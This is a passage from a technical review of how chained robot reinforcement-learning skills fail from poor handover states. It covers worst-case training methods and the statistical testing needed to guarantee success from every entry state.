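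The longest route needs about five skills: three movements within rooms and two doorway crossings. If each skill succeeded 95% of the time, even this route would succeed about 77% of the time. But the agent had learned to move within rooms by training in a single room of fixed shape, so unfamiliar rooms may explain much of the shortfall. Nouri and colleagues don't report how well each skill did alone in the new layouts. Those results would help separate the effect of unfamiliar rooms from that of bad handovers between skills.

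### Measuring individual entry states

A success rate in a chain is an average. If it is lower than the rate in separate tests, the skill must do badly from some entry states, because at least one value must be no higher than the average. In the kitchen chains, for example, some second skill must have a success probability of 0.39 or less from at least one state where it started, and the probability from the worst state may be much lower. If a chain shows no drop, the skill may still do badly from entry states reached by other routes.

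Repeated runs from the same state give more direct information. Wagh and colleagues ran the kitchen skills eight times from handover states, and every attempt failed. From the usual start states, a single attempt succeeded 35% of the time, and at least one of eight attempts always succeeded. They also trained a stronger type of policy on the same demonstrations, which succeeded from the usual start states but never from the handover states. This suggests that the skills had almost no chance of succeeding from the handover states, which an average over all starts would not have shown.

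The navigation results of Nouri and colleagues may hide a similar pattern. They tested 20 separately trained systems on ten layouts each, with 50 runs per layout. The start position, layout and trained policy were the same in each set of 50 runs, and neither the movement nor the policy had any randomness, so all 50 runs should end the same way. The reported success rate of 55.5% is exactly what 111 successes out of 200 combinations of system and layout would give. If that is how the figure arose, 111 combinations succeed on every run and the other 89 always fail, so 55.5% isn't the chance that a given system succeeds on a given layout.

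Recent benchmarks have begun to vary the start states deliberately. *ManiUnit* (2026) tests each robot skill alone from restored states, under three conditions that differ in the robot's configuration at entry, and averages the three scores. A skill with success rates of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30 would score 0.76, which understates its success rate in two conditions and greatly overstates it in the third. For planning that requires a guarantee for every entry state, the lowest score would be more useful, although the skill could do even worse from some states within that condition.

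Most of the robot experiments also leave the entry set undefined. If a skill learned to put a bowl away with the drawer closed, an open drawer could be a bad entry state or could be outside the entry set. Neary and colleagues only allow a subtask to start from a state in its entry set, so if the open drawer is outside it, the planner couldn't start the skill there. The observed drop is real in both cases, but a designer can't tell from it whether to retrain the skill or forbid the handover.

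The existing simulators could support a more direct test. One would define the entry set, save the states in which many different chains enter it, and run the skill repeatedly from each saved state to see how σ(s) varies and how much its average depends on the chain that led there. Wagh and colleagues already have part of what this test needs. Their ten chains reuse the same 13 skills in different orders, and they saved about 14,000 simulator states from moments when a skill had stalled, which they used to train a policy that puts the scene back in order. However, they report success rates by chain, not by entry state.

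## Training policies against their worst entry states

The kitchen skills failed when run in sequence because they were trained from their usual start states, not from the states that earlier skills left. Designers can train the later subtask more from the states where it fails. They can also train the earlier subtask to stop in states where the later one succeeds.

### Objectives that replace the average

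A learner normally maximizes the mean of σ(s) over the start distribution. The most direct alternative is to maximize the minimum of σ(s) over the entry set, which scores a policy only by its worst entry state. This is equivalent to a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the start distribution, since the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the worst state.

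A milder objective is the mean over the worst share α of the start distribution, the conditional value at risk described earlier. Under this objective, the adversary can make any start state at most 1/α times as likely as before.

We can use these objectives to compare the two doorway policies from earlier, the uneven one (0.99 from the centre, 0.30 from the edge) and the even one (0.94 from everywhere). For α of at least 0.05, the uneven policy's mean over the worst share α of starts is 0.99 − 0.0345/α, which is below 0.94 when α is below 0.69. So even a designer who averages over the worst two thirds of starts should prefer the even policy, although its ordinary average is lower (0.94 versus 0.9555).

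Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related game in which the adversary chooses a probability distribution over possible environments. Policies trained against the worst such distribution were more robust than those trained against a uniform one. The worst distribution depended on the problem, so a designer can't use the same pessimistic distribution for every problem.

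### Practising where the policy fails

A simple way to shift practice towards bad starts is to replay the start states of failed runs. In the doorway, starting with the uneven policy, this works as follows:

1. Run the policy 300 times from uniformly random points. About 13 runs fail, 10 or 11 of them from the edge.
2. Put the start states of the failed runs in a list. On average, 79% of the list is at the edge.
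3. Draw half of the next practice starts from the list and half uniformly. The edge now gets about 42% of the practice instead of 5%.
4. Train the policy from these starts.
5. Replace the list with the failures among the latest uniform starts, and go back to step 3.

With 42% of starts at the edge, the uneven policy averages 0.70 and the even policy still averages 0.94, so the learner can now raise its average by moving towards the even policy. Half of the starts are drawn uniformly, which keeps the learner practising in the centre and exposes new failures.

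However, this rule doesn't maximize the minimum. Let f(s) = 1 − σ(s) be the failure probability and μ the uniform distribution. Starts from the list occur in proportion to μ(s) × f(s). A small training step from s moves the policy against the gradient ∇f(s), which reduces f(s) fastest. Together, these steps move the policy against the sum of μ(s) × f(s) × ∇f(s), which is half the gradient of the mean of f(s)². So practice from the list alone minimizes the mean squared failure probability.

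Squaring penalizes very bad states, so the even policy scores better than the uneven one (0.0036 against 0.0246, where lower is better). But a policy with success probabilities of 0.99 in the centre and 0.80 at the edge scores 0.0021. It ranks above the even policy under this rule, although its worst-case success probability is 0.14 lower.

To maximize the minimum success rate, the learner has to accumulate sampling weights across rounds. For example, it could multiply each region's weight by e^f after every round, where f is the region's latest failure rate. While the policy still fails more often at the edge, the edge's share of starts rises from 5% to 9.5%, 17% and then 29% over three rounds. If the failure rates become equal, the shares stop changing, whereas the list in the simpler method would return to 5% edge starts. With small enough steps, and a learner that finds a nearly best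 policy for each distribution, such rules approach the best possible worst case. This result applies when a policy is chosen at random from all rounds, and the last policy alone may be worse.

Too much practice from hard starts can also slow learning, because a policy gets no reward from states where it never succeeds. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that starts closer to the reward make exploration easier, and that the learner can build on what it learns there to learn faster from harder starts.

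### Entry states that no policy can handle

Suppose the robot cannot move from 1% of the doorway patch. The minimum success probability is then 0 for every policy, so good and bad policies score the same on the objective. The list of failures also becomes less useful. If the policy succeeds with probability 0.99 from the rest of the centre and 0.94 from the edge, about 45% of the list will come from the 1% where the robot cannot move.

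So, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem for tasks in which the agent must avoid failures such as collisions indefinitely. Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, looks for the largest set of start conditions from which one policy can stay safe. It mixes practice from three distributions:

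- **Base:** the original start distribution.
- **Explore:** conditions that the learner has not yet handled safely.
- **Rehearsal:** conditions that the learner once handled but where the current policy does badly.

The environment is deterministic, so a single safe run proves that a condition is feasible, but a failed run doesn't prove that it is infeasible, because a better policy might have succeeded. So and colleagues therefore train a classifier on a mixture of past successes, always labelled feasible, and recent runs, labelled by their outcome. Suppose the mixture is half past successes and half recent runs, and a condition that the current policy no longer handles safely is equally common in both halves. Half of that condition's labels are still "feasible", whereas an infeasible condition never gets that label. An ideal classifier with a threshold below 0.5 would tell the two apart.

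They report that the method covered over 50% more of the challenging start conditions in simulated control tasks than the best existing method. Applying it to subtasks with random outcomes would be harder, since one success from s only shows that σ(s) is above zero. To preserve composability, designers would also have to remove any infeasible states from the exit sets of earlier subtasks.

### An adversary that chooses the next subtask

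The adversary can choose a difficult order of subtasks and let the policies bring the agent to a bad entry state, rather than placing it there directly. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, use this idea to train one policy per subtask for use in any order. They define a task as an infinite sequence of subtasks, and score a set of policies by its expected discounted reward on the worst sequence. In their racing example, the reward includes a bonus for completing each subtask.

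That example is a small car on tracks made from five kinds of segment. A policy that learns only to reach the end of its segment may leave the car close to a wall and facing it, which makes the next segment difficult. The policy should instead learn to finish with the car facing straight ahead.

#### The two-player game

Each state of the game consists of the environment's state s and the current subtask c. The learner chooses actions until the subtask is complete, and then the adversary chooses the next subtask. Let V(s, c) be the value of the game to the learner:

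- During a subtask, V(s, c) is the highest value, over all actions, of the reward plus γ times the expected value at the next state.
- At an exit state, V(s, c) is the lowest value of V(s, c′) over all possible next subtasks c′.

The full version also converts the car's position to the new segment's coordinates at each handover. A bad exit state lowers the value of the actions that lead to it, so training favors actions that end each subtask in a good state.

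This adversary is stronger than the worst fixed sequence because it can see where the agent stopped. Suppose a subtask leaves the robot in the left or right half of an exit with equal probability. From the left half, the robot can reach the next room's left exit with certainty and the right exit with probability 0.6. From the right half, these probabilities are reversed. Any next subtask fixed in advance succeeds with probability 0.8, but the adversary can always pick the harder exit, which lowers the probability to 0.6. Theorem 3.1 of Jothimurugan and colleagues states the general result that a policy's value in the game is a lower bound on its value on the worst sequence.

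#### The finite-state algorithm

With finitely many states and actions, the learner can keep a table Q(s, c, a) of the estimated value of action a in state s during subtask c. Jothimurugan and colleagues call their algorithm Robust Option Q-learning. It repeats three steps:

1. Take an action a, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Estimate the value of s′ as the highest table entry over the actions there. If s′ is an exit state, calculate this for each possible next subtask and take the lowest result.
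3. Move Q(s, c, a) a fraction of the way towards r + γ × the value of s′.

The table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if, for every entry, the fractions add up to infinity and their squares add up to a finite number (Theorem 4.1). Using 1/k for an entry's k-th update meets both conditions. In the proof, the expected update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest difference between corresponding entries of any two tables by at most γ. Taking the minimum over next subtasks doesn't increase that difference, so the process can converge to only one table.

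The first condition can hold only if the learner updates every entry infinitely often. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same requirement for minimax-Q learning, a general algorithm for two-player games. The theorem doesn't bound the error after a finite number of steps, and the optimal worst-case success probability may still be lower than a designer needs.

In the limit, the resulting policy is optimal in the game from every state at once, so the trade-off between average and worst entry states disappears.

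#### Two deep learning versions

For continuous states and actions, Jothimurugan and colleagues adapt soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards randomness in the policy to encourage exploration. Their first version, ROSAC, has separate policy and value networks for each subtask but no network for the adversary. At each exit state, ROSAC usually chooses whichever possible next subtask has the lowest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it chooses one at random.

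The asynchronous version, AROSAC, trains the subtasks in parallel. It treats each subtask as a separate problem that ends at the subtask's exit, with a final reward equal to the worst-case value of the exit state. After training each subtask for 10,000 steps with soft actor-critic, AROSAC updates these values, adds the exit states that the policies reached to a shared pool of start states, and trains again.

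#### Rooms and racing

In the rooms experiment, a robot moves through identical rooms with internal walls. Each room has left, right and upper exits, and a full run is five rooms long. In the racing experiment, a simulated F1/10th car must complete 25 segments, using 1,081 laser distance measurements to control its throttle and steering.

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested four other methods:

- **NAIVE** trains each subtask only to reach its exit, from start states that a person chose.
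- **DAGGER** does the same but collects its start states from the policies' own exits.
- **MADDPG** is a general algorithm for several learning agents, here the learner and the adversary.
- **PAIRED** trains an adversary to create difficult tasks for the learner.

They tested all the policies on random sequences and on sequences from Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many orders of subtasks to find one that makes the policies fail. The learning curves are averaged over ten training runs for the rooms and five for the car. ROSAC and AROSAC did better than all four other methods in both environments, and ROSAC did better than AROSAC. NAIVE and DAGGER could not complete long sequences.

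The comparison between DAGGER and AROSAC is the most informative, because they differ mainly in whether a subtask's reward depends on where it stops. DAGGER trains policies from the entry states that occur in use, but doesn't reward them for avoiding bad exit states. In the rooms, its policies sometimes stopped in the left half of an exit, from which the next room's right exit is hard to reach. Training from realistic entry states therefore wasn't enough for these chains.

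The adversary's choice of sequences mattered less. A version of ROSAC that always chose the next training subtask at random, but still valued each exit state by its worst next subtask, also learned good policies, though it needed more samples.

ROSAC also beat the rival methods on random sequences, so training for the worst case didn't visibly hurt average performance. But the experiments don't include a version that values exit states by the mean over next subtasks instead of the minimum. That would be the right comparison for measuring how much the worst-case objective lowers average performance.

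Performance was similar on random sequences and on those from tree search. Jothimurugan and colleagues explain that random choice often produces hard sequences when there are few subtasks. In the rooms, for example, 99 of the 243 possible five-subtask sequences contain a left exit followed by a right exit. A tester could try all 243, but the car has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible sequences of 25 segments of five kinds (fewer if impossible tracks are excluded), so tree search may find a bad one without finding the worst.

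### The worst sequence and the worst state

The worst sequence might not include the worst entry state. For a fixed set of policies, each sequence produces its own distributions of entry states, and the objective averages over those states. If no sequence leaves the agent in a particular entry state, failure from that state doesn't affect the score.

In the earlier example of two corridors to the doorway, the robot crosses successfully with probability 0.9555 after one corridor and 0.438 after the other. If no other corridor leads there, and the fraction of each corridor's arrivals that are at the edge doesn't depend on how the robot entered the corridor, the worst case over sequences is 0.438, while the infimum over entry states is 0.30.

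A planner could safely use 0.438 for every route through these two corridors. Like any average, this figure can become wrong if someone adds or retrains a corridor. The game also scores whole sequences, not individual subtasks, so training doesn't directly give a value for p_c.

### Finishing where the next subtask succeeds

The game improves both the later policies and the states in which the earlier ones stop. Other methods concentrate on the stopping states. In *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) argue that training each skill to handle more start states doesn't scale to long chains. A skill that accepts more varied starts may also end in more varied states, so the next skill has to handle an even wider range. A robot assembling furniture, for instance, can push the loose parts almost anywhere.

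Their method, T-STAR, gives a skill a bonus for ending in states like those from which the next skill has succeeded:

1. Train each skill separately from its usual start states, using rewards and demonstrations.
2. Run each skill again, starting 20% of runs from its usual states and 80% from the previous skill's end states. Save the start and end states of successful runs.
3. Train a discriminator for each skill. This network learns to output 1 for the skill's successful start states and 0 for the previous skill's end states.
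4. When the previous skill succeeds, multiply the discriminator's output at its end state by a large constant and add the result to its reward.
5. Update the skills and repeat from step 2.

An ideal discriminator outputs a/(a + b), where a is how common a state is among successful starts and b is how common it is among the previous skill's end states. For the corridor policy that leaves the robot at the edge 80% of the time, the output would be about 0.31 at the edge and 0.76 in the centre, so the policy earns more by finishing in the centre. If it learned to finish at the edge only 5% of the time, without succeeding less often, the whole route's success probability would rise from 0.429 to 0.936, but the crossing policy's infimum would still be 0.30.

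Lee and colleagues tested T-STAR with a simulated robot arm that assembled a table and a chair in four stages each. They mainly compared it with policy sequencing, which also trains each skill from the previous skill's end states but gives no bonus for where a skill stops. Both methods used 200 million simulation steps in total.

| Task and measure | Policy sequencing | T-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Table, complete assembly | 59% | 87% |
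| Table, mean share of stages completed | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Chair, complete assembly | 0% | 56% |
| Chair, mean share of stages completed | 0.77 | 0.89 |

On the chair, policy sequencing learned the first three stages but not the last. Lee and colleagues plotted 300 end states of the third skill at several points during training. The end states spread out as training continued without the bonus, but became more concentrated with it, as the theory predicts.

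However, the chair figures for policy sequencing are inconsistent. If no run completes all four stages, the mean share can't exceed 0.75, but the reported mean is 0.77. The two measures may come from different sets of runs or different saved policies.

If 59% of runs on the table finish and runs complete 0.63 of the task on average, the failed runs complete only about 0.10 on average, less than half of one leg. Most of them must then have failed at the first leg, before any handover. So part of T-STAR's gain on the table may come from more reliable training of the first skill, although the inconsistency in the chair results makes such calculations uncertain.

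The results are also somewhat optimistic, because adversarial training was unstable and Lee and colleagues reported the best saved version from each run. In addition, the arm returned to its initial pose after each stage, so only the positions of the furniture parts varied at a handover.

T-STAR prepares each skill for one particular successor. In a library of subtasks, a good exit state for a left turn to start from may be a bad one for a right turn. Jothimurugan and colleagues address this with a game that values each exit state according to its worst possible successor.

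### Newer methods for handovers

*LodeStar* (2025) similarly divides earlier remedies into methods that make the next skill accept more start states and methods that align the boundaries between skills. According to the paper, most of these methods need extensive interaction with the environment, annotated demonstrations or a lot of computation.

Nouri and colleagues avoid demonstrations in their cube-lifting task. To train each later skill, they run the previous one 500 times, pool its successful end states, and start the new skill from states drawn uniformly from that pool. Common end states get the most practice, so the method trains for average success after the previous skill, not for the worst case. An end state that occurs once in 1,000 runs has about a 39% chance of being in the pool.

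*AtomBridge* (2026), tested with vision-language-action models in laboratory experiments, leaves the policies unchanged. When one skill ends, it moves the robot to a "ready state" for the next, similar to the states in the demonstrations before the robot touched its target. Wagh and colleagues also keep the original skills, but they use their policy for restoring the scene only when a skill stalls, and the skill then resumes.

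An inserted movement can fail. If a movement to the centre of the doorway succeeds with probability 0.95, the robot crosses with probability 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, whichever corridor it came from. This is much higher than the 0.438 for the worse corridor, but slightly lower than the 0.9555 that the better corridor already gives. Moving the robot only when it stops at the edge would avoid this loss.

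### Why a better minimum in training is not a guarantee

Methods that search for bad entry states can still miss them. If a policy always fails from 0.1% of the doorway patch, 300 uniform practice starts have only a 26% chance of including a point in that region, so in most rounds the list of failures would contain no start from it. The problem is worse with many dimensions, such as a robot's joint angles and the positions of several objects, because the bad region can be a far smaller share of the entry set.

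ROSAC's adversary depends on the value networks in a similar way. If a network overestimates how well a subtask will go from some exit state, the adversary tends to choose another subtask there. The overestimated subtask then gets little practice from that state, and the error may last until a random choice exposes it.

The worst entry state can also change during training. More practice at the edge may make the policy less reliable from a state in the centre that used to be safe, and a success rate from an earlier round then applies only to the earlier policy. The lowest success rate seen in training is therefore not a valid p_c. A designer has to freeze the policy and then gather separate evidence of how it performs from every entry state.

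## What test runs can show about every entry state

Running a frozen policy many times gives the most direct evidence about it. The conclusions a tester can draw depend on how they choose the entry states and how many times they run the policy from each one.

### Two kinds of chance

In a run from a random entry state, the starting state s is drawn at random, and the policy then succeeds from s with probability σ(s). Counting successes alone does not separate these two sources of randomness.

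In the 300-run test of Neary and colleagues, each run starts from a newly drawn entry state, so the distribution of the total number of successes depends only on the mean of σ(s). We therefore can't use the total to tell the doorway policy (success probability 0.99 from the centre and 0.30 from the edge) from a policy that succeeds with probability 0.9555 from every entry state.

Repeated runs from the same state can show that σ(s) varies, though not how low it goes. Suppose the tester still uses 300 runs, but draws 150 entry states and runs the policy twice from each. With the even policy, the probability that both runs from a drawn state fail is 0.0445², or about 0.002, so the tester should expect 0.3 double failures. With the doorway policy, the probability is 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.70², or about 0.025, so the tester should expect 3.7.

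Either test can miss a small bad region. If the edge were only 0.5% of the patch, the probability that none of 300 uniform draws landed there would be 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 0.22. Some runs from the edge succeed, so the probability of seeing no failure from there is higher, about 0.35. A single failure from the edge wouldn't stand out either, because the tester would expect about four failures in total, three of them from the centre.

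### Testing every state of a finite entry set

If the entry set is finite, as in the grid labyrinth, the tester can run the policy repeatedly from each state. Suppose the tester divides the 300 runs equally among four entry states, 75 from each, and every run succeeds. At 95% confidence, the lower bound on σ(s) for each state is 0.05^(1/75), or about 0.961, because a state with a lower success probability would produce 75 successes in a row less than 5% of the time. 300 successes in 300 runs would support a lower bound of 0.990 on the average over uniformly random starts.

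Any of the four bounds could be wrong, so the usual correction divides the permitted error by the number of states. Each bound may then be wrong with probability 0.0125, which lowers the bounds to 0.943. All four then hold at once with 95% confidence.

A tester who only wants the lowest bound, to use as p_c, doesn't need this correction. One of the states is the worst, even if nobody knows which, and the lowest of the four bounds can exceed the infimum only if the bound for that state is too high. The correction matters if the tester also uses the other bounds, for example to decide which states to remove from the entry set.

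It also matters across subtasks, because the theorem requires every p_c to be valid. For a chain of five subtasks and 95% confidence overall, each p_c may be wrong with probability 0.01. If all 1,500 test runs succeed, 75 from each state, they support a p_c of 0.940 for each subtask and a guarantee of 0.940⁵, or about 0.74, for the chain.

To guarantee a 0.95 probability of success for the chain, the tester would need 449 straight successes from each of the 20 entry states, or 8,980 in total. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.999 from every entry state would fail about nine of these runs, so the tester would have to plan for some failures, which takes more runs.

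Correcting for the number of states requires relatively few extra runs per state, because the runs per state grow only with the logarithm of that number. If no run fails, showing that σ(s) is at least 0.95 takes 59 runs for a single state and 203 runs for each of 1,600 states. Most of the increase in total runs comes from having to test 1,600 states instead of one.

### Bounding the share of bad entry states

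A continuous entry set has too many states to test one by one, but the tester can sample some and bound the share of the rest that do worse. Suppose first that the tester can determine σ(s) exactly for each sampled state. Draw N states independently from the start distribution, and let p be the lowest value of σ(s) among them. Then, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, at most a share ε of the start distribution has σ(s) below p. The proof has three steps:

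1. Let W be the worst share ε of the start distribution, ranked by σ(s).
2. If at least one sampled state lies in W, then p is no higher than the success probability of any state outside W. Every state with σ(s) below p must then be inside W, so these states make up at most a share ε.
3. All N samples miss W with probability (1 − ε)^N.

With 300 samples and 95% confidence, ε is about 1%. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Nonlinear Safety-Critical Optimal Control* (2023) uses the same formula to judge how close the best of N uniformly sampled decisions is to the best possible.

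The formula is the simplest case of the scenario approach, which Campi and Garatti developed for optimization under uncertain constraints. An optimizer chooses d numbers that satisfy N randomly sampled constraints, and the theory bounds the probability that the solution violates a new one. In the test above, d = 1 because the tester chooses only p, the highest number such that p ≤ σ(s) for every sampled state. A new state violates the constraint if its σ(s) is below p.

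For d chosen numbers, *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) gives the general bound. If the problem is convex and has a unique solution, the probability that the violation probability exceeds ε is at most

Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. For d = 1 this is (1 − ε)^N again.

*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes the approach as attractive because it works for any distribution and because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, where β is the permitted probability of error. For ε = 0.01, the test above needs 299 samples at β = 0.05 and 1,375 at β = 0.000001.

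Choosing more numbers requires more samples. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) quotes a simpler sufficient condition, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), where d is how many numbers are chosen. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, 800 samples are enough with one chosen number and 2,600 with ten. If the designer had trained the policy on the sampled states, its thousands of network weights would all count as chosen numbers, and the condition wouldn't apply anyway because training a neural network isn't a convex problem. So the tester should draw fresh states after freezing the policy, when only p remains to be chosen.

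#### When the success probabilities are estimates

In practice the tester has to estimate σ(s) from runs, which brings back the second kind of chance. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) extended the scenario approach to this situation in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. One of their examples is a simulated drone that must reach a target in varying weather. The weather condition corresponds to an entry state, because it is drawn at random and the outcome of a flight under that condition is also random.

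They tested the policy in 300 conditions not used for training, with up to a million runs in each. For each condition, they used the runs to compute a lower bound on the success probability, with at most a 0.0001 probability that the bound was wrong. The probability that at least one of the 300 bounds was wrong could therefore be as high as about 3%, which is more than the 1% error they allowed overall. In their proof, they therefore assume only that most of the bounds are valid and count the few others as violations.

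For the drone, the lowest bound was 0.710. With 99% confidence, the policy does worse than this in at most 2.7% of weather conditions. If the success probabilities were known exactly, the simple formula would give 1.5%. In 1,000 new conditions, the policy did worse than 0.710 in 0.3%. The tester can also discard the worst results to get a higher guarantee that covers a smaller share of conditions. With the ten lowest discarded, the bound on the share of conditions that fall below the guarantee rises to 7.5%, and the measured share was 5.7%.

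Schnitzer and colleagues used the runs to estimate the transition probabilities of each environment, but their theorem works with any valid lower bounds. For a subtask, counting successes would be enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 11,500 runs from an entry state give a lower bound 0.02 below the measured success rate, with an error probability of 0.0001. For 300 entry states, that is about 3.5 million runs.

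#### Why the remaining share matters

A policy can pass this test and still fail every time from some entry states, if those states are a small enough share of the test's start distribution. A chain may arrive in the bad 1% much more often than test runs start there.

If the density ratio between arrivals and test starts is at most C, the robot arrives in the bad share with probability at most Cε, so its success probability in use is at least p(1 − Cε). With p = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.912 for C = 4 and zero for C = 100. The result is therefore an average guarantee for a limited range of entry distributions, which is weaker than what the every-state theorem requires.

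*Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) gives a geometric example of the same problem. The task is to find a point on the right side of every tangent line to a circle, but the optimizer is given only five of the lines. Its solution is on the right side of all five and on the wrong side of 20% of the others. If the solution must also stay a certain distance from each of the five lines, it ends up on the right side of every tangent line. A margin can work this way only if unsampled constraints resemble nearby sampled ones, and a similar assumption makes it possible to test a policy on a grid.

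### Testing a grid of entry states

Suppose the success probability σ(s) has a known Lipschitz constant L in the maximum norm, meaning that if two entry states differ by at most r in every coordinate, their success probabilities differ by at most L × r. The tester can then test a grid of entry states and subtract a margin from the measured success rates to cover the states in between.

Suppose the entry set has four coordinates, each from 0 to 1, and L = 1. The tester allows 0.02 for the distance between grid points and 0.02 for sampling error, and wants 95% confidence that all the estimates are within the sampling allowance.

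1. Every entry state must lie within 0.02 of a grid point, so neighbouring points can be 0.04 apart. That takes 25 points along each coordinate, or 25⁴ = 390,625 in total.
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the success rate in m runs exceeds the true probability by 0.02 or more with probability at most exp(−2m × 0.02²). Setting this equal to 0.05/390,625 gives m = ln(7,812,500)/0.0008, or about 19,800 runs per point.
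3. The whole test takes 390,625 × 19,800 runs, or nearly 8 billion.

If the lowest measured success rate is 0.99, the tester can conclude that σ(s) is at least 0.95 for every entry state. Unlike the share bound, this guarantee covers every state and can serve as p_c.

The cost depends mainly on the number of coordinates:

| Coordinates | Grid points | Runs per point | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
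| 1 | 25 | 7,800 | 190,000 |
| 2 | 625 | 11,800 | 7.4 million |
| 4 | 390,625 | 19,800 | 7.7 billion |
| 6 | 244 million | 27,900 | 6.8 trillion |

How long this takes depends on the simulator. *Verification and Parameter Synthesis for Stochastic Systems using Optimistic Optimization* (Musavi, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports running 800,000 simulations of a simple model of cars in a lane in about ten minutes. At that speed, the four-coordinate test would take 67 days. Simulating contact between a robot and objects is slower. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a paper from a company that develops robot testing software, reports 30,000 simulated pick-and-place runs in just under 14 hours on one workstation. At that rate, the test would take about 400 years.

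The tester can use fewer runs if only the lowest bound matters, because the correction for the number of points is then unnecessary, as with the finite entry set. About 3,750 runs per point are enough in that case, or 1.5 billion in total. Hoeffding's inequality also requires more runs than necessary when success rates are close to 1. With a tighter bound, 149 runs per point would be enough, but only if all 58 million runs succeeded.

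#### Where the assumption fails

A Lipschitz constant of 1 is optimistic because it requires a drop in success probability from 0.99 to 0.30 to spread over at least 0.69 of the width of the entry set. If the drop happens over a strip 0.05 wide, L has to be about 14. The grid then needs 350 points along each coordinate, and the test takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ runs.

Contacts and walls can make σ(s) change suddenly. Without randomness, a robot that just clears a door frame succeeds, while one that starts slightly to the left may hit the frame and fail. σ(s) then jumps from 1 to 0, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Musavi and colleagues note that σ(s) is continuous if the probabilities of the next state change continuously with the present state. A collision can break this condition.

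Random movement smooths the jump, but may not smooth it enough to make a grid practical. Suppose the robot clears the frame if its starting position plus a normally distributed error exceeds some threshold. The steepest slope of σ(s) is then 0.4 divided by the standard deviation of the error. If that standard deviation is 0.01 and the entry set has width 1, L is about 40, and a four-coordinate grid needs 10¹² points.

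The test runs can't supply the missing constant L either. Very different success rates at two entry states give a lower limit on L, but the success rate could always drop more steeply between two other states. An upper limit has to come from knowledge of the policy and the physics.

### Searching for failing entry states

A tester can refute a guarantee by finding one entry state with σ(s) below p, without covering the whole entry set. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls this falsification and notes that it can use a non-exhaustive search and needs fewer assumptions than verification.

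When outcomes are random, a single failed run is only weak evidence that σ(s) is below 0.95, because the policy fails one run in twenty from a state with σ(s) = 0.95. The tester needs to run the policy again from the same state. If σ(s) were at least 0.95, the probability of five or more failures in 20 new runs would be at most 0.003. The runs have to be new because the search selected the state for having failed. A tester who rechecks hundreds of states should also expect a few false alarms at this threshold.

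#### Concentrating runs on suspicious regions

Musavi and colleagues treat the search as an optimization problem. Their tool, HooVer, looks for the initial state with the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state, such as a collision:

1. Divide the set of initial states into cells.
2. Give each cell an optimistic score: its measured collision rate, plus allowances for sampling error and for variation within the cell.
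3. Follow the highest scores down to a small cell, run the system several times from a state in it, split the cell and update the scores.
4. When the budget runs out, return the best state found in the smallest cells.

The number of repeated runs in step 3 has to balance the two kinds of chance. With a budget of 800,000 runs on the car model, HooVer found a collision probability of about 0.975 with 10 to 400 runs per chosen state. With 6,400 runs per state, it estimated each probability very precisely but could examine only about 116 cells. It missed the worst region, and the highest collision probability it found was 0.894.

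Musavi and colleagues also prove that the expected gap between the worst state and the one found shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/(d+2)), where N is the number of runs and d measures how quickly the number of nearly worst cells grows as the cells get smaller. Halving the gap takes about four times as many runs if d = 0 and 64 times as many if d = 4. The proof assumes that the collision probability doesn't drop suddenly near its maximum. The bound also contains constants that are usually unknown, so it doesn't give a number for a particular system. Musavi and colleagues could not measure the gap in the car experiments because the true maximum was unknown.

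Narrow peaks in failure probability are the hardest to find. In an artificial example, the failure probability reached 0.3 at the centre of a square and fell off around it. For the sharpest peak tested, it was above 0.15 in only 0.065% of the square, so 300 uniformly random points would all miss that region with probability 0.82. HooVer needed far more runs for such peaks than for broad ones. It did better than PlasmaLab, an established tool, when the budget was large, but worse when it was small.

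Rare-event simulation also directs runs towards likely failures, but usually to estimate how often they happen. Suppose the tester knows that the edge of the doorway is risky and makes up 0.5% of the patch. Out of 300 runs, uniform sampling would start only one or two at the edge, so the tester starts 150 there instead. To recover the average under uniform starts, the tester multiplies the edge's failure rate by 0.005 and the centre's by 0.995, and adds the results. This method measures both rates well, but it requires knowing where the edge is. Each rate is still an average over its region, so an even worse corner of the edge could go unnoticed.

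#### Recent searches with learned models

Simulators are often too slow for searches of this size, so some methods first learn to predict which starts will fail. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's training log to build a world model, a neural network that predicts how an episode unfolds. A search algorithm proposes start configurations, the world model plays each one out several times, and the simulator runs only those that look likely to fail.

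With the same number of simulator runs as the strongest earlier methods, the method's best versions found, on average, 29% more new failures in a parking agent, 22% more in a simulated humanoid and 79% more in a self-driving car.

Xu and colleagues also found a problem in how earlier studies counted failures. Training logs record how the agent did at the time, and it may have changed since. When they re-ran 4,547 parking configurations with the final agent, 71 recorded failures had become successes and 20 recorded successes had become failures. The failure rate dropped from 2.6% to 1.4%. A failure recorded during training therefore can't refute a guarantee for the final policy.

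Predicted failures need the same check. *StressDream* (2026) steers video world models towards pessimistic predictions, which sometimes show failures for robot runs that succeeded. The paper argues that many of those runs were risky. That may be true, but only repeating them from the same state would show how often they fail.

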